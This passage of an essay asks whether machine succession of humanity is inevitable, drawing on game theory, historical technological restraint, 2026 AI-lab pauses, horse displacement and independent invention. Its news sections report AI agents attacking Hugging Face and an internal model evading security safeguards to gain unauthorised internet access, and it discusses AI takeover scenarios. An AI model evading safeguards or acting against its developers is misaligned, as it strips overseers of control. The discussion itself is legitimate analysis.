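Richard Sutton goes further and calls succession inevitable. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that humanity has no government or shared view that could settle how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. His successors include "augmented humans" as well as digital minds, so some of the outcomes he predicts could leave living people in charge. He also does not defend the claim that intelligence brings power, which needs something like Hendrycks's account of delegation to support it. Sutton wants any change to be voluntary, but this is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because without a shared view nobody could consent on humanity's behalf.

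### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to keep people in charge of their armies and industries (restrain) or put machines in charge (hand over). The scores below are invented. A's score comes first, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hands over** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A scores one point more by handing over, whatever state B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B hands over. B is in the same position. Both states therefore hand over and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, because each state still gains a point by breaking its promise.

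A penalty reverses the result if it takes more than one point from an offender on average. If the fine for handing over is 2 points and inspectors catch three in four offenders, an offender loses 1.5 points on average. Handing over then yields 2.5 points if the other state restrains itself and −0.5 if it does not, so restraint is better either way. The same fine is too small if inspectors catch fewer than half the offenders. Someone must also be able to collect the fine, which is difficult when the offender is a great power.

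Verification without a penalty changes nothing if the states choose only once, since A does better by handing over no matter what it learns about B. It can help if they choose again every year and each restrains itself only as long as the other does. A state that cheats unnoticed for four years gains four points. Once its rival notices and hands over too, both score 1 a year instead of 3, so the cheat loses its whole gain in two years. But this works only if the rival can still respond. If a four-year lead is enough to defeat the rival permanently, inspectors have to discover the cheating much sooner.

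A single government over both territories would compare the totals, which are 6 points if both hold back, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. It would choose restraint, though it would still have to police companies and officials who could gain by breaking the rule. One remedy Hendrycks discusses is an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that keeps other AIs in check. If that group came to hold most of the power, the remedy would amount to a takeover.

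The scores also assume that a state which hands over alone comes out ahead. Suppose instead that its machines are hard to control and its score falls from 4 to 2. A then does best by making the same choice as B. With these scores, A should restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to restrain. Believing that a handover is inevitable can therefore help to bring it about. Taylor Dotson (2015) examines how citizens come to hold technocratic beliefs, including the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable. Two states that both believed this about AI would hand over, even if each would have restrained had it expected the other to.

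### Technologies that people have held back

If Dafoe is right, restraint should fail where a technology gives a large advantage and rivals are free to use it. Four well-known cases provide a rough test of this.

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies used them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns had united the country, they restricted gunmaking to a few licensed workshops. From the end of the Shimabara rebellion in 1638 until American warships arrived in 1853, guns played little part in Japanese politics and hardly improved. Japan never gave them up entirely, since many farmers kept guns to protect their crops from animals. Guns offered a decisive advantage in battle, but the shoguns faced no strong rival at home and little pressure from abroad. Once foreign fleets threatened the country, Japanese lords hurried to buy modern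 weapons, and the shogunate fell in 1868.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a huge programme until about 1992, which gave it no decisive advantage. Restraint in using these weapons has lasted longer. No state has used them on a large scale in war since Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War. Generals found them slow, hard to aim and dangerous to their own side, and the great powers had nuclear weapons to deter one another.

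Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in the 29 years since. Many countries forbid it and most people find it repugnant. The procedure was also very unreliable, since Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts. No state falls behind by abstaining, because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other.

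The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, and US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. The British and French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has flown faster than sound since. Supersonic airliners were unattractive commercially because fuel costs were high and each Concorde had only about a hundred seats, so their disappearance was as much a commercial failure as a decision not to use the technology. Air forces, for which speed can be decisive, kept their supersonic aircraft.

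These cases fit Dafoe's account. Biological weapons, cloning and supersonic airliners offered no decisive advantage. Guns did, and Japan could neglect them only as long as one government ruled and outsiders stayed away. If machines that make decisions bring a large military or economic advantage, these cases are poor precedents for refusing them. But four famous cases are not a fair sample. Technologies that people rejected early leave few records, and it is easy to conclude afterwards that a rejected technology was not worth having.

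None of these restraints has lasted anywhere near the thousand years Dick allows for the transition to machines. Restraint has to hold in every century, because a single lasting takeover would end it. A civilisation with a 1 per cent chance of abandoning its restraint in each century would have about a 37 per cent chance of still holding back after 10,000 years.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

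In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company was behaving like state A, which has no reason to restrain itself alone.

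Calls for a slowdown grew over the summer, including a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the most advanced AI development as "sort of paused", though the companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that month after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, it again delayed training its most powerful models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had evaded security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that this pause had a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

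On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for evaluators inside AI companies, joint action by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down. Two days later, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported President Trump's answer that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that the United States stays ahead.

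Trump repeated his refusal at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing any "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". Either version is a setback for those who want a common rule, since American law alone cannot bind Chinese companies.

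Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. Anthropic gave up this time without a matching promise from its rivals, which does not fit the simplest version of the competition argument, in which no company in a close race slows down unless its rivals do too.

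Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive pressure and investors' demands. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

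Outsiders cannot easily check such delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. It also notes that the company's share prospectus had already listed the delay among its business risks. Anthropic has begun to give evaluators the same access as employees, which could provide some verification. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a common yardstick. But laboratories calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist admits, so the figures are hard to compare.

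Amodei's proposed law would add penalties by letting regulators block training and releases that fail a safety standard. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he thinks only a law can ensure that every company complies. UA.News also reports that rivals who agreed with each other to slow down could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. By early December the companies had only a voluntary accord with the White House. Under it they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027.

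The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is far shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. Whether the restraint lasted would depend on China. If it seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

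Lifland and Amodei also disagree about the scores in the table. Amodei believes careful developers can make the risks very small, and says he would stop if he came to believe otherwise. Someone who thinks the machines would escape their builders' control sees little advantage in building them first. Better evidence about whether people can control advanced AI could therefore change a company's behaviour even without an inspector or a treaty, provided its rivals believed the evidence too.

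### Handing over willingly

A civilisation that was free to choose might still choose succession. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are demonstrably safer, it makes sense for people to drive far less. If machines proved better at preventing disease and disaster, refusing their decisions would lead to more deaths.

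Amodei denies wanting people to surrender their free will. He says society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also opposes handing society over to AI. OpenAI proposes limiting how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a well-behaved system if they could not understand it.

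The comparison with cars does not show that machines would succeed us, because passengers who let a machine steer still choose the destination. Voters could likewise let machines run hospitals while keeping the power to change the rules. That power might weaken if people could no longer judge the machines' work. A succession that began this way would not require rival states, so a single world government would not necessarily prevent it.

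### Would other species compete?

Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in their success at spreading. Any species that evolved by it had ancestors that competed for limited resources, so some tendency to rivalry is likely on other planets too. Hendrycks accepts that evolution can also produce cooperation, and gives ants as an example. But ants that cooperate within a colony often fight other colonies, and a species whose members were perfectly loyal to their own nations could still be divided into hostile ones.

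The argument requires a species to be competitive and still divided into several independent groups when it learns to build capable machines. Human history gives only one example of this. Oceans and mountains helped to keep human states apart, while faster ships, railways and telegraphs made larger empires possible. On a planet with one small habitable continent, a single state might have conquered the rest long before anyone invented a computer. A species that communicated much better than people do might have united peacefully. Sutton's observation that no government dominates humanity is true today, but it need not be true of other technological species.

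Competition is therefore a good reason to expect takeover in divided civilisations where machines bring a decisive advantage, and a weaker reason elsewhere. Nobody knows what proportion of the civilisations able to build such machines are divided, but suppose, for illustration, that takeover follows in 80 per cent of the divided ones and 20 per cent of the united ones. The overall probability of takeover is then 62 per cent if 70 per cent of these civilisations are divided, and 38 per cent if only 30 per cent are.

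A united civilisation could also become divided again by settling other planetary systems. Its central government could not inspect a distant colony in time to stop it from building forbidden machines. A civilisation that wanted to maintain its ban would have a reason to stay in its own planetary system.

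## How far have machines replaced people on Earth?

Competition has already led people to hand a great deal of work to machines. Engines replaced muscle power, electronic computers replaced people who calculated for a living, and AI systems now do some office and laboratory work. This history is the only direct evidence of how far machines replace people in a technological civilisation.

### Horses and engines

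The most complete replacement so far happened to horses. Their numbers kept growing through most of the Industrial Revolution, even though railways took over long-distance transport. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports, for example, that 29 coaches ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830 and only one in 1833. But the railways also created more local traffic to and from their stations, which horses pulled. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

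The internal combustion engine ended this growth once engineers had built it into vehicles that could do nearly everything a horse did. Cities replaced their horses quickly. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) reports that the number of American horses living outside farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. On farms, the number of horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and took about four decades to fall below 3 million. In the table below, the farm power estimates and the 1960 animal count come from Olmstead and Rhode, and the earlier animal counts come from a US government report, Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959).

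| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97% |

Farmers replaced the horse one task at a time. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* explains that the first petrol tractors were excellent for ploughing but too heavy and too low to drive through growing corn or cotton. In a 1915 sales booklet, a tractor maker assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. Ten years later International Harvester was selling a lighter, higher tractor for row crops. Rubber tyres followed in 1932, and in 1934 the company began selling a model small enough for farms with a single horse or mule.

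How far tractors had replaced work animals on American farms by 1940 depends on the measure used. More than half of farms still had animals and no tractor, and fewer than one in twenty had a tractor and no animals. Yet tractors already supplied about two thirds of the horsepower, partly because the larger farms had bought them first.

Tractors replaced people as well. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors saved American farmers at least 3.44 billion hours of labour a year, the work of about 1.7 million people. That was equal to a quarter of those still working on farms. Many former farm workers moved to factory and service jobs in the cities. Farms became larger and fewer, but farmers still decided what to plant.

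### Calculation

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. During the Second World War the US Army employed many of them to work out the paths of artillery shells. One path took about 20 hours with a desk calculator, but about 30 seconds on ENIAC, the electronic computer the Army unveiled in 1946. Six of the women who had done these calculations became ENIAC's first programmers. Scientists and engineers soon wanted far more calculations, but they gave the extra work to machines, and the occupation disappeared within a few decades.

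Horses stayed in use in the age of railways because demand for transport grew and trains could not deliver to the door. Growing demand for calculation did not protect the jobs of human computers, because the new machines could do every kind of arithmetic that people did.

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, the economist Wassily Leontief (1979) recalled that a million long-distance telephone calls had required several thousand operators thirty years earlier, several hundred ten years after that, and a few dozen by 1979. He noted that the number of calls per operator would be highest just before the company dismissed the last operator. Similarly, the harvest per horse rose steadily while farmers were getting rid of their horses. High and rising output per worker therefore does not show that a job is safe.

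### Leontief's comparison of workers with horses

Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses had lost theirs in farming. He has been wrong so far, since American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 but has generally stayed well below that level since, and median real wages have not fallen. But horses also did well for most of a century before their numbers collapsed, so workers' good record to date does not refute him.

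Some economists object that people will always have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning the one where the machines' lead over them is smallest. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why this did not help horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but its lead is smaller in ploughing. If a farmer with 3 acres to plough gives one of them to the horse, the tractor has a fifth of the day free to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. At 10 cents a ton-mile (an invented price), the horse earns its owner a dollar a day. If feed, stabling and care cost $1.20 a day, the farmer is better off without it. A worker will always have a comparative advantage in some task, but that task may not pay enough to live on.

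An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) dates "peak horse" in the United States to the 1910s, after which another horse was no longer worth its feed and care. It asks what "peak human" would look like, and what would then happen to people who own no property.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that demand for human labour could fall as demand for horses did, but argue that people, unlike horses, can own capital and live on the income from it. People can also vote for higher taxes on the owners of machines or for limits on what machines may do, and they can revolt if their government ignores them. People also want some services from other people, such as teaching, sport and the company in a familiar bar. Leontief had made part of this argument in 1979, when he wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. He recommended shorter working hours and public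 support for family incomes. Workers had once taken part of the gain from machinery as free time. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but it had hardly shortened since.

The weak point in this reply is that people own very unequal amounts. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. They suggest a "robot dividend" modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014.

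Both the comparison and the reply are mainly about income, whereas succession is about control. People could live comfortably on dividends from companies run by machines. Property and votes give people control only while managers, officials and judges carry out what owners and voters decide, and machines might one day do those jobs too. So people's property and votes are strong evidence that they are in charge now, but weaker evidence that they will stay in charge.

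Horses are also a poor model for takeover and continuation, since they never had any control to lose. They did not even control their own numbers, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. According to Csorba's figures, slaughter for animal food accounted for only 6 per cent of the decline on farms in 1940, although its share later rose to nearly half. Most of the early decline must have come from farmers who did not replace animals they sold or that died. Horses did not die out either. Americans had about 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, more than in 1960, and kept almost all of them for recreation.

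### Office work and AI research

AI systems have extended automation to reading, writing and programming. In 2025 Anthropic found that in 77 per cent of businesses' uses of Claude through its programming interface, the user delegated a task instead of working on it with the model. On Claude's website the share was about half. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take a person longer, but could still do large parts of some jobs, including those of data entry keyers and database architects.

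AI research is especially important for the succession claim because machines that improve machines would speed up construction. Anthropic measures its progress on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, but no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic produced these figures about its own product and used its own models to make the ratings.

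AI can do a large share of the work without greatly speeding it up. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of the work, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a newer estimate on 5 November, after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff between 12 August and 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On those central figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is compatible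 with what Anthropic said in August. But the interval is too wide to determine whether AI has doubled the pace.

METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. He said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

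Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of independence more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, though the outcome fits METR's finding that researchers at Anthropic use the models mainly as assistants.

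Choosing what to do next may be harder for machines than carrying it out, but they are improving at both. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

The effect on jobs is easiest to see within a single company. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time in March 2026, and that junior technical hiring fell from 27 to 9 per cent. But the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people's instructions, decisions or approval. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from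 10 per cent the previous autumn. Anthropic is not a typical employer, because it develops the models and its staff have strong reasons to use them.

### From tasks to the species

Machines can take over a task without taking over the whole job, because most jobs consist of many tasks. They can take over whole jobs while people still decide what work gets done. Even if machines made every important decision, the human species could survive.

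| What machines replace | Best evidence on Earth | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| A task | Ploughing, arithmetic, much programming | Complete for many tasks |
| A job | Human computers, most telephone operators | Complete for some occupations |
| A decision-maker | Agents that choose their own steps under supervision | Routine decisions only |
| A species | None | Not begun |

The evidence is strongest for tasks and jobs, because employers and governments have counted workers, horses and machines for more than a century. Nobody keeps comparable statistics on decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that the company's programming agent was working on its own for longer periods. This is evidence that people are delegating more work to the agent, but they can still reject what it produces.

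Construction, one of the three steps in the succession claim, is under way. Machines are far stronger than people and far better at calculation, and they do a growing share of research, but they cannot yet do everything needed to run a civilisation as well as people can.

Machines have not begun to take over, but people have begun delegating to them in ways that could lead to a takeover. Companies and governments still own the computers, set the goals and can switch the systems off, as developers did when they paused training in 2026. Agents have sometimes acted against their developers' wishes, most seriously in the attack on Hugging Face, but none gained lasting control of anything.

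Continuation has not begun either. More than eight billion people are alive, and the machines depend on them to mine ore, make chips, build power stations and carry out repairs. If everyone died tomorrow, the data centres would soon stop. Human civilisation is therefore not yet an instance of the pattern.

### What extrapolation would assume

The two published values for Claude's share of research fit several different trends, so the outcome remains uncertain. If the share "led" by Claude had kept multiplying at the rate it did between February and August, it would have reached 100 per cent by about the middle of November 2026. If it rises by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100 per cent in early 2028. It could also level off well below that, as many such curves do. Even at 100 per cent, a person would still supervise every task, because that is how the scale defines AL4.

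A longer data series tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has been doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, could manage tasks of at least 16 hours. At that rate, seven more doublings would bring this to about 2,000 hours, a person's working year, by mid-2028. But 16 hours was already near the limit of what METR could measure, and the figure is for tasks that a model completes only half the time. The projection also assumes that test tasks resemble real work, in which goals change and nobody has written down what counts as success.

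Extrapolating from research to the whole economy requires a further assumption, that machines will become general substitutes for people, as tractors and motor vehicles did for horses, and not partial ones like the railway. A discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts this into a simple model. Total output Y comes partly from people working with machines and partly from machines working alone:

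Y = A_h × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + A_r × K_r

L is the amount of human labour. K_h is the capital that people work with, such as tools and computers, and K_r is the capital in fully automated production. A_h and A_r measure how productive each method is, and α, which economists often set at two thirds, is the weight of labour in the method that uses people. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so as full automation improves, they spend less on equipment for people, who then produce less.

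In this model, wages do not fall only if A_h grows at least 1 − α times as fast as A_r, or a third as fast when α is two thirds. If full automation improves by 10 per cent a year and the technology that helps people by 2 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and halve in roughly 35 years. If the second rate is 4 per cent, wages rise by about 1 per cent a year. Whether people are displaced as horses were therefore depends on small differences in growth rates that nobody can forecast. The model also leaves out anything voters might do in response.

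The available data cannot settle these questions. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, judges existing evidence insufficient for forecasting how far AI research will become automated, and notes that most of this evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. Even a reliable forecast would cover only how AI is built. To predict that machines will succeed people, one would also have to assume that people will give up the power to overrule them, and that machines will learn to run mines, chip factories and power stations without human help.

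## Is human history one case or many?

Horses, human computers and AI research are all examples from a single civilisation. For most of the past, though, that civilisation consisted of societies that knew nothing of one another. People reached the Americas at least 15,000 years ago, before anyone had begun to farm, and their descendants had almost no contact with the rest of the world until 1492. If separated societies took the same steps independently, human history contains several separate cases of those steps.

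### Farms, states, writing and metal

Farming began many times. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, identify at least 11 regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently, mainly in two periods, from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. In the Americas, people domesticated crops thousands of years before animals, while in Africa, Arabia and India the animals came first. Early farmers did not need to foresee domestication for it to happen. Those who cut cereals with sickles mostly brought home, and later sowed, the seeds that clung to the stalk. Over some 2,000 to 4,000 years, wheat, barley and rice lost the ability to scatter their own seed.

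States also arose several times. Archaeologists call a state primary if it developed without contact with an existing state. *Territorial expansion and primary state formation* (Spencer 2010) examines six areas where this happened: Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus Valley, China, Mesoamerica and Peru. *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states* (Sandeford 2018) counts ten by treating some neighbours separately and adding Hawai‘i and Tiwanaku in Bolivia. *The Emergence of Pristine States* also considers Tonga and ancient Ghana.

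The longer lists include some neighbours that were hardly separate. Uruk, in southern Iraq, began to grow quickly after the state at Susa, in south-western Iran, collapsed and many people left the area. Hawai‘i was far more isolated. No more than 100 people founded its first society in about AD 800, and within 1,000 years it had become a state of several hundred thousand people with six levels of administration. However, the founders were Polynesians who already knew how to farm, so Hawai‘i is a separate trial of state-building but not of farming.

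People invented writing less often. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) puts the number of independent inventions at at least three or four, in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica. The doubt mainly concerns Egypt, which had contact with Mesopotamia. The undeciphered script of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) may be a fifth case. *The invention of writing on Rapa Nui (Easter Island)* radiocarbon-dates the wood of one tablet to the mid-fifteenth century, long before Europeans arrived in the 1720s, but someone may have carved it later. Writing is not essential to a large state either, since the Incas ran an empire using records on knotted cords.

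People invented metal smelting at least twice, because people in the Andes learned to extract copper from ore independently of Eurasia. Archaeologists disagree about how many times people invented it within Eurasia. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived.

### A trial that ended early

By 1492 the Americas had farms, cities, states, writing and smelted copper. This is the best evidence that human societies tend to get at least that far. But they got there at very different times. According to Sandeford, Susa was a state by about 3500 BC, and Monte Albán in southern Mexico became one more than 3,000 years later, between 300 and 100 BC.

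About 5,400 years passed between the state at Susa and the first electronic computers. If Mexico had taken as long, it would have had computers in about AD 5200, so the Spanish conquest came roughly a third of the way through that period. There is no reason to think the two histories would have kept the same pace, but the comparison shows that the Americas' lack of industry proves little. The Americas, like human civilisation as a whole, are a censored case, meaning that the record stops before the outcome is known.

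Several later steps happened only once. Modern science took shape in Europe in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, drawing on Greek, Arabic and Indian learning. Mechanised industry began in Britain in the eighteenth century, and within decades British machines and mechanics had reached Belgium and the United States. After that, no country had any reason to invent the steam-powered factory for itself.

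China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) comes closest to a failed trial. Its people printed books, used gunpowder in war and made iron on a large scale, yet China had not industrialised five centuries later. Evidently, a rich and inventive society does not always industrialise. But one society that did not industrialise and one that did are far too few to estimate how often such societies do.

### Inventors who have the same idea

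The record looks much richer for single inventions. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) quotes its examples of the steamboat, with five claimants, and the electric railway, with at least six. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 261 cases, according to (Roughly) Daily, and noticed that several scholars had independently identified the pattern of multiple discovery. He argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem.

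Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of successes cannot show how common such coincidences are. Surveys that start from all research projects give much lower figures. In structural biology, for example, 2.9 per cent of proteins had separate teams working on them. Clancy estimates from such studies that if one researcher abandons an idea, someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it in any given year. At that rate, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent.

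Important ideas attract more people, which raises the yearly chance of discovery. If that chance is 10 per cent, the chance that an idea remains undiscovered for 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust, but the positions of the branches and twigs are not. The succession claim allows centuries, so the exact date of an invention matters little to it. Even at 2.5 per cent a year, the chance that an idea stays undiscovered for two centuries is below 1 per cent, provided people remain equally interested in it.

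Computing was one of the important ideas. Between 1940 and 1946 engineers completed at least six large calculating machines:

- George Stibitz's at Bell Labs, Konrad Zuse's Z3 in Berlin and the Harvard Mark I, which all used relays or other moving parts;
- the Atanasoff–Berry Computer in Iowa, the British codebreaking machine Colossus and ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes.

Zuse worked in wartime Germany, and the British kept Colossus secret, so the teams could not all have copied one another. Yet all six built with parts that the telephone, radio and office-machine industries already made, and had learned much the same mathematics. Some teams had closer links. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's designers, visited John Atanasoff in 1941 to see his machine. In 1973 an American court ruled that ENIAC's designers had derived the electronic digital computer from Atanasoff.

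American and Chinese AI laboratories are even more closely connected. Both build language models on the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google published in 2017. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasons at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, along with its method. DeepSeek's engineers had to work out much themselves, but they already knew that such a model was possible. Their success shows that OpenAI was not indispensable, but not that China would have developed language models alone.

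Research communities diverge when they lose contact. Clancy reports that during the First World War, citations of scientists on the enemy side fell by 85 per cent from their pre-war level, and the subjects the two sides published on grew less alike each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on problems like one that had stumped him for 20 years. If a few years or decades of partial separation have this effect, much of the agreement among modern inventors probably comes from reading the same journals.

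### How many trials the connected cases are worth

Statisticians allow for such connections by calculating an effective sample size, the number of fully independent cases that would be as informative as the connected ones. If there are n cases and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. When n measurements are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. When each pair has a positive correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is equivalent to having fewer independent measurements. If ρ is 1, all the cases together count as one.

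Suppose the six computing projects had a correlation of 0.8. The denominator is then 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5, and the effective sample size is 6/5, or 1.2. Adding more projects would hardly help, because at this correlation the effective sample size can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. Eleven farming regions with a correlation of 0.2 would count as about 3.7 independent cases. Both correlations are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

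Societies can develop in correlated ways without any contact. *Let's go fishing* notes that the first domesticated species appeared in different regions at surprisingly similar times, around the end of the last ice age. If farming had begun at random moments in the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, only about one start in seventeen would have fallen in the last 12,000 years, but all the known ones did. A warmer climate may have made farming possible in many places at once, although archaeologists have also proposed growing populations and competitive feasting, and they have not agreed on a single cause. If the ice age had never ended, all eleven trials might have failed together.

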